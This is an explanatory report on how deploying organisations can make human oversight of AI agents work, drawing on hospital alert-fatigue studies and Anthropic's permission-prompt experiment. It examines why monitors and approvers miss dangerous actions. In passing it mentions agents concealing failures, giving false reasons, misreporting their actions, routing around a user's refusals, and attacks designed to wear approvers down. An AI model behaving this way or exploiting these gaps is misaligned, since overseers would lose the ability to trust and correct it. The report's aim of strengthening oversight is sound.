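# Making human oversight of AI agents work: what deploying organisations must change

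## What human oversight of an AI agent consists of

Human oversight of an automated system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Chemical plant operators and pilots flying on autopilot have done this for decades, and psychologists have studied its failures for nearly as long. Oversight matters again now because companies and public bodies hand whole tasks to AI agents, usually with an assurance that a person will check the work.

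Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, being near the system does not make someone an overseer. Somebody has to choose the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it makes harms fewer and milder, so a person who clicks "approve" all day contributes nothing unless those approvals help prevent or reduce harm.

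### Agents, providers, deployers and overseers

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts through tools such as commands, files, accounts or payments. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until the agent finishes or needs a person's input. It gives the example of an agent that processes receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, categorises the expense and submits it through the company's expense system. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might ask permission to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, and then carry on.

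Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the "harness" (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment in which they run. An organisation that buys an agent usually cannot change the model, but it can often change the other three parts, for instance by requiring confirmation before the agent submits any expense, or by keeping the agent off the shared drive.

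The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers (European Commission, *Article 3*). A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private use. A software company that runs its own agent in-house is both.

The overseer is the person assigned to check, approve, correct or stop what the system does. With agents, this is very often the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) focuses on this double role, in which the same person wants the job finished and has to judge whether each step is safe.

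### Four forms of oversight

The most familiar form is approving single actions. For example, an office worker might let an agent read her calendar freely but require it to ask before sending anyone an invitation. Each request is a permission prompt, and a human is "in the loop" when the action can't proceed without a person's approval. The great advantage of this arrangement is that the person can stop an action before it takes effect. If the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the interaction "notification rather than control."

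*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents run long and complex chains of them, and recommends checkpoints that depend on how risky and how reversible an action is. Even with fewer requests, users may still approve them without proper review. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" when agents consult the user only at failures, high-risk moments or points the user has chosen.

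A person can also oversee an agent by approving its plan instead of each action. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy a shared folder of contracts might read the steps it proposes, strike one out and let it run. Anthropic added a Plan Mode to its coding agent, Claude Code, because users sometimes tuned out repeated approval prompts, and it finds that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. But a plan only describes the steps in advance, so a person who approves "move old contracts to the archive" cannot foresee that the agent will later enter the wrong folder name.

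*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. When these developers reviewed an agent's work, they relied heavily on its plan, treating it as a faithful record of what the agent had done.

The third form of oversight is watching the agent as it runs. For example, a user might watch an agent work through their email inbox, ready to stop it. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator had a "watch mode" that required this on sensitive sites. People rarely do it unless required to. Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never sought out the agent's reasoning as it worked, and some noticed trouble only through rough cues such as an unusually long run. The interviewers suspect this is partly because the developers had split the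 work into small tasks that finished quickly. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described skipping the reasoning that agents display, or giving up on it, because there was too much of it.

The last form of oversight is reviewing finished work, as when a teacher checks tests that an AI has graded. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists did almost the same task. Participants had 20 minutes to review 82 graded answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer they had learned the AI handled poorly. The developers in Dhanorkar's study also discussed this form of oversight more than any other. It works for a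 draft or a grade, which a person can still change, but is much less useful for a payment that has already left the account.

Dhanorkar and colleagues also count the settings that developers choose beforehand as part of oversight, such as a list of things an agent may never delete. Nobody checks the agent's action when such a rule applies, but the rule helps by leaving the overseer fewer mistakes to catch.

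### Oversight as a chain

For a check to prevent harm, four things have to happen in order. Something such as a permission prompt, an alarm or an odd line in a log has to flag the problem. A person has to see the flag and judge it correctly, and then someone with the authority to act has to do so in time. Gaube and colleagues divide the work similarly. In their account, monitoring depends on whether the overseer has the right information, notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention depends on whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether any workable action exists.

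The chance of preventing harm is the product of the chances at each step:

P(harm prevented) = P(flagged) × P(seen | flagged) × P(judged correctly | flagged and seen) × P(acted on in time | flagged, seen and judged correctly)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability applies only to cases that passed the earlier steps. As a made-up example, suppose the system flags 90% of harmful actions, and people see 80% of those flags, correctly judge 70% of the flags they see, and act in time on 90% of the ones they judge correctly. Oversight then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 45%, of harmful actions. More than half are not stopped, even though none of the four rates looks alarming on its own.

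The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. Even if the other three steps were perfect, this organisation would stop only 70% of harmful actions, because judgement fails in the other 30%. Improving an already strong step adds little. Perfect flagging would raise the total from 45% to 50%, while perfect judgement would raise it to 65%.

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that an overseer stops, out of those the overseer is shown. It covers only the last three steps, and here it is about 50%. It can look acceptable even when most harmful actions never reach an overseer. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) addresses this earlier gap by testing whether monitors can find consequential choices that an agent never brought to the user's attention.

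Changing one of the four factors can change another. If a deployer makes the alarms more sensitive, so that they flag 99% of harmful actions instead of 90%, the extra false alarms might cut the share that people see from 80% to 50%. The total then falls to 31%. Permission prompts are an extreme case of this trade-off, since they flag every action of a given type, harmless or not, and leave the overseer to find the harmful one.

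The formula also describes a single check. Two checks that each stop 45% of harmful actions would together stop about 70% if they failed independently, but that is a strong assumption. When the person approving the plan and the person reviewing the result both rely on the agent's own account, one false account can make both checks fail.

### How attention and judgement fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, without enough checking. For example, a manager might approve an odd invoice because the software marked it as fine or did not flag it, even though they would have questioned the same invoice from a colleague. EU law names this bias and requires providers to deliver high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of it (European Commission, *Article 14*), although people can still have the bias when they know about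 it.

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts after a person has seen many irrelevant or repeated ones. When the alerts are permission prompts, it is usually called approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Unlike automation bias, fatigue does not require trust, so someone who distrusts an agent can still start approving its prompts without reading them.

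Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the system has done, what state things are in, and what is likely to happen next. It takes time to build. Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that operators who controlled industrial plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An overseer who gets a prompt forty minutes into an agent's run has had no such preparation, and may have to decide from one line of text.

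Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, built a wider argument around such observations. Designers automate because they think the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, which is often the hard part. The operator must also watch for rare faults, although vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Skills and knowledge fade without use (deskilling), so the operator is out of practice when the machine fails. And if the computer is there because it decides better than a person, the person has little basis for checking its decisions, a task Bainbridge called impossible. Her examples came from process plants and flight decks. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found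 that the same ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### Three explanations of failure

When an overseer fails to stop a harmful action, one possible explanation is that the organisation arranged the work badly. It may have sent too many alerts, sent them to the wrong person, or given that person too little time, training or authority. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. If the arrangement is the problem, the same people overseeing the same model should stop more harmful actions once the deployer changes it.

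A rival explanation is that the model is at fault, because it makes mistakes that a better one would not make or misleads the person checking it. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents gave reasons that did not match what drove their actions, and to reports that concealed failures. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong perhaps 10% of the time about why it had done something, and was so confident that "you don't get to know". If this explanation is right, replacing the model should help more than reorganising the staff.

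The job may also be impossible for any person at that speed or volume. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a serious possibility, especially where several agents interact or where an agent takes irreversible actions. Bainbridge's impossible task is an earlier version of the same idea. If the job is impossible, no affordable mix of staffing, training and alert design will raise the catch rate far enough.

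The last explanation can easily turn into the first, because speed and volume are partly the deployer's choice. A company whose agent issues a thousand refunds an hour could limit it to twenty, which a person could read. The objection, which *Regulating AI Agents* also raises, is that oversight can take away the autonomy that made the agent worth having. So oversight described as "impossible" will often be possible, but only with limits the deployer is unwilling to accept. Slowing the agent down doesn't help, though, when the overseer couldn't tell a good decision from a bad one even with all day to review it.

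### What hospitals and aircraft maintenance can tell us

Research on how people oversee AI agents is only a few years old, but hospitals and airlines have used machine warnings for much longer. In hospitals, clinical decision support software warns doctors when, for example, a new prescription clashes with a patient's allergy. In aircraft maintenance, sensors and software alert engineers that a part may be wearing out. Both settings include every step from the alert to a trained person with the authority to act, and in both the organisation can influence how many alerts go out and who receives them.

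They also help to separate the explanations for failed oversight. An allergy checker can be wrong so often that doctors stop reading its warnings, but it does not hide what it did, so concealment cannot explain why doctors miss its correct warnings. The way the hospital arranged the work becomes a more likely cause.

The comparison has limits because these warning systems only advise. If a doctor ignores an alert, harm still requires a person to act, such as by writing or giving the prescription. An agent acts on its own, so a careless approval may be the last human step before a deletion or a payment. Agents also produce far more to review. Mitchell and colleagues list reasoning traces, tool choices, plans and exchanges between components, which arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully read them. The evidence from hospitals and hangars about how people respond to too many warnings or to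 unclear responsibility still applies to agents, but the catch rates measured there do not.

Agents may also misreport what they did, and outsiders may help them do so. The Singapore Consensus cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear approvers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. An overseer who doubts an agent's report may have only the agent's summary and a log too long to read, whereas a doctor who doubts an allergy warning can look at the patient's chart.

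## How many alerts people can take seriously

Every warning system has a threshold for how suspicious something must look before the system interrupts a person. A hospital can warn a doctor about every dose above the recommended maximum, or only about doses at least twice that high. Helicopter engineers make a similar choice when they decide how much vibration should trigger a warning. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems, but it also gives people more alerts to read, and they can miss the real problems among the false alarms.

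### The arithmetic of false alarms

Sensitivity, written s, is the share of harmful actions that set off an alert. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless actions that set one off, and the base rate, p, is the share of all actions that are harmful. Real alerts therefore amount to s·p of all actions, and false alarms to f·(1−p). Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is the real alerts divided by all the alerts:

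PPV = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 0.1% are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. The overseer gets 90 real alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of the alerts are real. Most alerts are false because there are so many more harmless actions than harmful ones that even 1% of them far outnumber the real alerts.

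Moving the threshold changes s and f together. The table shows what might happen to the same 100,000 actions at three threshold settings. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | s | f | Real alerts | False alarms | PPV | Harmful actions never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 99 | 4,995 | 2% | 1 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 10 |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% | 30 |

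The best setting depends on the overseer. If she stops half of the 90 harmful actions she sees at the middle setting, she stops 45. To beat that at the high setting, she has to stop more than 64% of the 70 she sees. She may well manage it with 170 alerts to read instead of 1,089, but the formula doesn't account for attention, so the deployer has to measure whether she does.

A deployer can also raise the PPV without a better monitor, by limiting the monitor to riskier actions. If it covers only deletions and payments, and 1% of those are harmful, the same monitor reaches a PPV of 48%. The drawback is that harm from any other kind of action goes unflagged. Permission prompts, by contrast, flag every action, so s and f are both 100% and the PPV equals the base rate. In the example, one prompt in a thousand would be for a harmful action.

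In real hospitals, the share of alerts that are relevant can be about as low as in the worked example. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that reviewers judged 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%) at one hospital in 2019 and 2020 to be clinically relevant. The reviewers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share for all of the hospital's alerts was probably higher.

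### What clinicians do with their alerts

The best-known figures on medication alerts are old, dating from the years when electronic prescribing was spreading through American medicine. In one large set of outpatient records, prescribers overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 53%. Reviewers checked 600 of those overrides against patients' charts and judged about half appropriate.

Overrides were more common at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where staff overrode 73% of allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years. About 60% of the overrides reviewed there were appropriate, but the share varied by type of alert, from 98% for duplicate-drug alerts to 2% for alerts suggesting a substitute for a patient with weak kidneys. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary of this work on the US government's patient-safety site, AHRQ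 PSNet, adds that such alerts "have yet to improve clinical outcomes."

Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed responses to 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics in 2015 and 2016. Clinicians closed 67% of the inpatient alerts and 39% of the outpatient ones in under three seconds, or about 60% overall. The study excluded drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts because the software could not time those accurately. Elias and colleagues think many of the messages went unread. Some of the quick responses may still have been sensible, since a doctor who has seen a message many times doesn't need to read it again.

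This took surprisingly few alerts. The median clinician at Duke saw 12 a month and spent less than a minute on them in total, though the busiest 5% averaged 169 a month. Most of the alerts clinicians saw were administrative. Safety warnings made up 59 of the 75 different alerts in the study but only about 4% of the interruptions. The rest of the interruptions were about missing data, forgotten steps and billing. Clinicians kept the safety warnings open for about twice as long as the others.

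*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why people stop responding to alerts. Clinicians might be overloaded, with too much to sort through and too little of it informative, or they might become desensitised to an alert by seeing it repeatedly over months. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013, who received about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and screening, and 326,000 drug alerts.

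Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, so a clinician who would accept 20% of reminders might accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Responses to six newly introduced reminders did not fade over time, except for one about flu jabs, probably because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated.

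These findings fit overload better than desensitisation. However, Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not change anyone's alerts, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. They cite an earlier experiment in which responses to one repeated alert, about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. At Duke, the time doctors spent on a new blood-pressure alert fell from 10 seconds to 6 by the third month and then stayed there, which could be due to fatigue or practice.

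Newer figures are no more encouraging, though they cover different alerts and so can't show a trend. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) covers pop-ups at Mayo Clinic hospitals in the first half of 2023. Staff overrode about 95% of the most troublesome alerts and 75% of the rest. One of the worst, which warned nurses about patients' suicidal thoughts, appeared 141,431 times in six months, and nurses took no action 98% of the time. In a survey reported in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 76% of physicians called alerts helpful, but 55% admitted dismissing them unread.

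Nobody has found a number of alerts that people can reliably take seriously. The closest evidence, cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), is that British nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance than those who got fewer than 10, but this was their own impression at one point in time. A cap on alerts wouldn't be enough, given how quickly clinicians at Duke closed a dozen a month. Timing and relevance matter too. A junior doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal", and an alert about anything else is in the way.

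### Why a high override rate proves little

If only 8% of alerts are real, a perfect overseer will override 92% of them, so these override rates are not failure rates. Suppose two people each receive the 1,089 alerts from the earlier example and each block 90 actions, which gives them identical override rates. If one reads carefully and blocks exactly the 90 harmful actions, while the other has given up reading and blocks 90 at random, the second person will stop only about seven harmful actions.

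A very high override rate can be mostly justified. In intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, staff overrode 88.5% of the main types of medication alert between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 overrides, from categories chosen for their clinical importance, and found 82% appropriate. Many of the alerts were plainly mistaken. For example, the software warned about two blood thinners when the doctor was stopping one to start the other.

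The unjustified overrides still mattered. Reviewers linked them to 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 overrides, compared with 2.7 for the appropriate ones. Nearly all of these injuries were only possibly due to the drug, so the difference is better evidence that the pharmacists could tell risky overrides from safe ones than of how many patients were harmed.

A slightly lower override rate can accompany much worse decisions. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and that only 29.4% of the overrides reviewed were appropriate. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29%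 to 100%.

Measured acceptance rates depend on how researchers count. A doctor may dismiss a warning about a high dose and then lower the dose a minute later, which registers as an override if researchers count only clicks. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 studies of medication alerts, three of which measured acceptance both by counting clicks and by checking the chart for later changes. Checking the chart gave rates about twice as high, though some doctors might have made those changes without any alert. Researchers can also overestimate how often doctors act on alerts if they rely on the reasons doctors give for overriding them. Hussain and colleagues cite research that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases where doctors overrode an alert on the grounds that they would monitor the patient.

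*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) advises managers to look beyond the override rate to how many alerts each role receives, how many of them need action, how quickly people respond, why they override alerts and what happens to patients afterwards. Organisations that deploy agents could collect most of the same data. Approving a permission prompt is equivalent to overriding an alert, so a high approval rate is as ambiguous as a high override rate. However, someone who approves an agent's command in two seconds is less likely to have background knowledge that justifies the speed than a doctor who overrides an alert as quickly.

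### What happened when hospitals cut their alerts

A change of software at the same Boston hospital had already shown, unintentionally, how much depends on the organisation. The hospital had spent years tuning the alerts in a records system it had built itself, and lost that tuning when it switched to a commercial system in May 2015. Alerts increased about fivefold, and staff began overriding some types far more often. Half of the kidney-related overrides in the intensive care review came from warnings about potassium and magnesium that the old system had never shown and that the reviewers considered clinically insignificant. The drop in alert quality explains the increase in overrides better than any decline in the doctors does.

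Several hospitals have since tried to reduce their alerts, and have found that a few alerts cause a large share of the interruptions and overrides. *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* (Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, where 25 of nearly 170 alerts produced 90% of the interruptions. One had fired several hundred times for a single patient because it would stop only when someone completed a missing piece of nursing paperwork, and staff couldn't tell this from the message. The team fixed or removed the worst alerts, and weekly interruptions fell from 7,250 to 4,400. At Mayo, 11 of about 1,500 alerts caused nearly half of all overrides.

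*A Discount Approach to Reducing Nursing Alert Burden* (2024) describes a smaller effort, led by one nurse informaticist (a nurse who specialises in computer systems) at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta. According to the abstract, alerts fell by 58% while the share that nurses acted on rose from 8.1% to 17.3%. On these figures, nurses acted on slightly fewer alerts than before, despite the higher share. For every 100 alerts before the change, they acted on 8.1. Afterwards there were 42 alerts for every earlier 100, and they acted on 7.3 of them (17.3% of 42).

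The body of the paper gives different numbers. Nurses saw 532,265 alerts in the first half of 2022 and 308,846 in the second half, a 42% cut, and the share they acted on rose from 7.9% to 16.0%. The 58% figure matches a later period, the first half of 2023. If the figures in the body are right, the number of alerts acted on rose by about 18%, from roughly 42,000 to 49,400, while the number dismissed fell far more, from about 490,000 to 259,000. So the main gain was that nurses had fewer alerts to dismiss, and whether they also acted on more alerts depends on which figures one uses.

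The work took about 74 staff hours over three months. The hospital estimates that it saved nurses 83 hours a month, assuming that each alert had taken 8 seconds. If nurses instead took 2.4 seconds, the median for clinicians treating inpatients at Duke, the saving was closer to 25 hours a month. Even at that rate, the project would have saved as much staff time as it took within about three months, not counting any benefit from fewer interruptions.

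### What to do with each alert

Removing an alert is the simplest remedy, but people fear that the alert might have prevented harm. The evidence that removal is safe is limited but reassuring. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that dropped two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 messages a month, with no significant change in prescribing. This suggests that the messages achieved very little. It doesn't show whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which is the main reason for removing any. A more cautious option is to suppress repeats. In the New York clinics, about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

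Retargeting sends the alert to someone better placed to deal with it. At Mayo, infection-control staff had used one alert to find patients who lacked the right isolation precautions. A later version also interrupted bedside nurses, who considered the task outside their job. When the hospital ended universal masking in 2023, the alert fired far more often and came to account for almost 10% of all overrides. The review team recommended sending it silently to infection-control staff alone, but gave no figures on whether that helped.

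Hussain and colleagues provide better evidence for retargeting, which was the only common design change in their review that appeared to raise acceptance. In four of the studies they reviewed, the alert went to a pharmacist, who decided whether to raise it with the prescriber. Prescribers accepted this advice more often, and more consistently, than advice from pop-ups. Four studies are not many, and higher acceptance doesn't necessarily mean healthier patients. Retargeting probably works because pharmacists filter out false alarms, as a team of nurses does for one of Kaiser Permanente's warning systems. The alerts that get through have a higher PPV, but the hospital has to pay someone to do the filtering.

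A passive alert, such as a coloured flag on the chart, does not interrupt people, so they may miss it. In a usability test reported in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, 7 of 12 clinicians did not quickly notice the passive version of an alert and needed someone to point it out.

Still, the best evidence on outcomes for any of these changes comes from replacing a pop-up with something passive. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes how the University of Rochester Medical Center replaced a pop-up that told staff to order infection precautions for patients with possible COVID symptoms. The pop-up appeared about 8,200 times a week, yet staff ordered the precautions for only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms.

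The hospital first added a button that let staff who weren't treating the patient dismiss the alert, but this didn't stop the alert from coming back, and the number of alerts rose. The hospital then raised the threshold from one symptom to two. The number of alerts fell, but the share of patients with precautions also fell, to 14%. This illustrates the trade-off in the table, because any extra attention staff gave to the less frequent alerts did not make up for the patients who were no longer flagged.

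Then the hospital dropped the pop-up in its emergency, inpatient and urgent care areas. When a doctor ordered a COVID test and marked the patient as having symptoms, the software now added the precautions to the same order. The share of patients with precautions rose to 61%, and weekly alerts fell to more than 80% below their starting level. There was no comparison group, and the pandemic was changing at the same time, so the new design may not explain all of the improvement. The order form made the safe choice the default, so nobody had to remember it. The closest equivalent for an agent would be software that makes a backup before every deletion, instead of asking a person whether the deletion looks safe.

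Tiering sorts alerts by severity so that only the most severe interrupt people's work. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital. The clinicians among them accepted false alarms and forced interruptions for serious dangers but not for minor ones. The evidence that tiering works is mixed. Khan and Schnipper cite earlier research in which it raised acceptance of severe and moderate drug-interaction warnings, but Hussain and colleagues saw no clear benefit across the studies they compared. Tiering can help only if someone is willing to put most alerts in the lower tiers.

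That willingness is often missing, because the people who choose the threshold don't have to read the alerts. A committee that removes a warning may get the blame if a patient later comes to harm, while keeping it takes up the time of hundreds of clinicians, a few seconds at a time. One committee member told Khan and Schnipper that the balance leans towards the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting." Someone on the computing side said that an alert with even 20% acceptance was "really good". The hospital reviewed alerts that staff accepted about 1% of the time or less, but the committees that had asked for them often resisted removing them. The hospital retired at most two a month out of thousands, and at that rate retiring 1,000 would take more than 40 years.

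Giving every alert a named owner and a review date is meant to prevent this build-up. The owner must show that the alert still does some good, or it is removed. The Rochester pop-up had no such plan when the hospital introduced it early in the pandemic, and it outlasted the shortages of protective equipment that had helped to justify it. Mayo's reviewers concluded that each alert needs a continuing owner in the clinical departments. Nobody has tested whether ownership by itself improves outcomes, so the argument for it relies on what happens to alerts without owners.

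It's easier still to stop a bad alert before anyone sees it. The Boston hospital runs new alerts silently for a few weeks, recording when each would have fired. A deployer can do the same with a monitor for an AI agent, and read a sample of the silent alerts to estimate the PPV. Finding out what the monitor misses is harder, because in the example at the middle threshold, only about one unflagged action in 10,000 is harmful. Reading unflagged actions at random would almost never turn one up. It would be better to plant some known errors and see how many the monitor flags.

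## What happens when people approve an agent's actions one by one

Most of the evidence on permission prompts comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Programmers were among the first people to use agents all day, and they should be better able than most people to judge the actions an agent proposes.

### What the person sees

In a case that Anthropic adapted from its log of internal incidents, a programmer asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a line of work kept separate from a project's main version. Some branches were only on the programmer's own computer, and others were on a server that her whole team used. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The programmer may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

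An agent that needs approval for each action shows the programmer each command and waits for her answer before running it. Claude Code originally worked this way by default, asking before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The programmer can approve the command, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask again about commands like it. If she reads such commands fluently, she can see that one would delete branches on a server, but not whether a colleague still needs one of them.

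Telling the agent not to ask again can permit far more than the user intends. A standing rule that allows Python, for instance, lets the agent run any Python program it writes, which is nearly the same as having no prompts. A refusal may also block less than the user meant it to. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The developer couldn't tell whether this approach complied with the refusals.

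### How often people say yes

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier post put the figure at 93%. Most prompts are probably for harmless actions, so these high approval rates don't prove that people have stopped reading, just as a high override rate in a hospital doesn't.

Users reject plans much more often than individual commands, turning down 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a command, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful plans they catch. A plan contains more to disagree with, and someone may reject it because it is clumsy or because they have changed their mind.

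Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that allow nearly as much, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. About 62% have at some point switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. For these people, the number of actions that never produce a prompt matters more than the catch rate on prompts.

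People describe their own habits a little more favourably. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which would be a sensible way to use limited attention if they do it reliably.

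In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference is small enough to be chance. So a company can't assume that developers who review code carefully also review actions carefully. This matters because a command can expose a password or delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code.

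Developers who knew about the risks didn't report closer review either. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more unreviewed approvals than others, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers and can't explain the pattern, but they give little reason to expect people to review more closely when the stakes are high.

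### One dangerous command in each session

Measuring how often people catch dangerous actions requires knowing which actions are dangerous, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

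Anthropic used the same 1,053 commands to compare the testers with the classifier in "auto mode", which it was about to make the default in Claude Code. The classifier is a second AI model. It reviews actions that could do real damage and blocks those it judges unsafe. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

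| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a deployer used both checks and stopped any command that either one rejected, it would stop 943 commands instead of 937. Adding the person raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. For those six extra catches, people had to answer every prompt in all 1,053 sessions, or about 3,500 prompts per extra catch, assuming 20 prompts a session.

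The person adds so little partly because the two checks tended to fail on the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the two checks had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. Perhaps some commands showed fewer obvious signs of danger, so both the testers and the classifier were more likely to allow them.

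Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than track the same person over time. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only a small part of the missed commands. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and still missed more than 80%. Deployers should not expect much from only cutting the number of prompts or giving people more breaks.

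### How far the result can be trusted

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to hope for this result, since an agent that rarely stops to ask can work for hours on larger tasks. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and with over a thousand testers, the 13.6% is unlikely to be far off through chance. It is less clear whether the same thing would happen to people doing their own work.

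The testers had no stake in the code, with no colleagues who would lose work and no database to restore. They may also have guessed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% of developers said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. So some of the 910 approvals may have rested on a reasonable guess that the setting was safe, and the testers might have refused the same actions on a live system.

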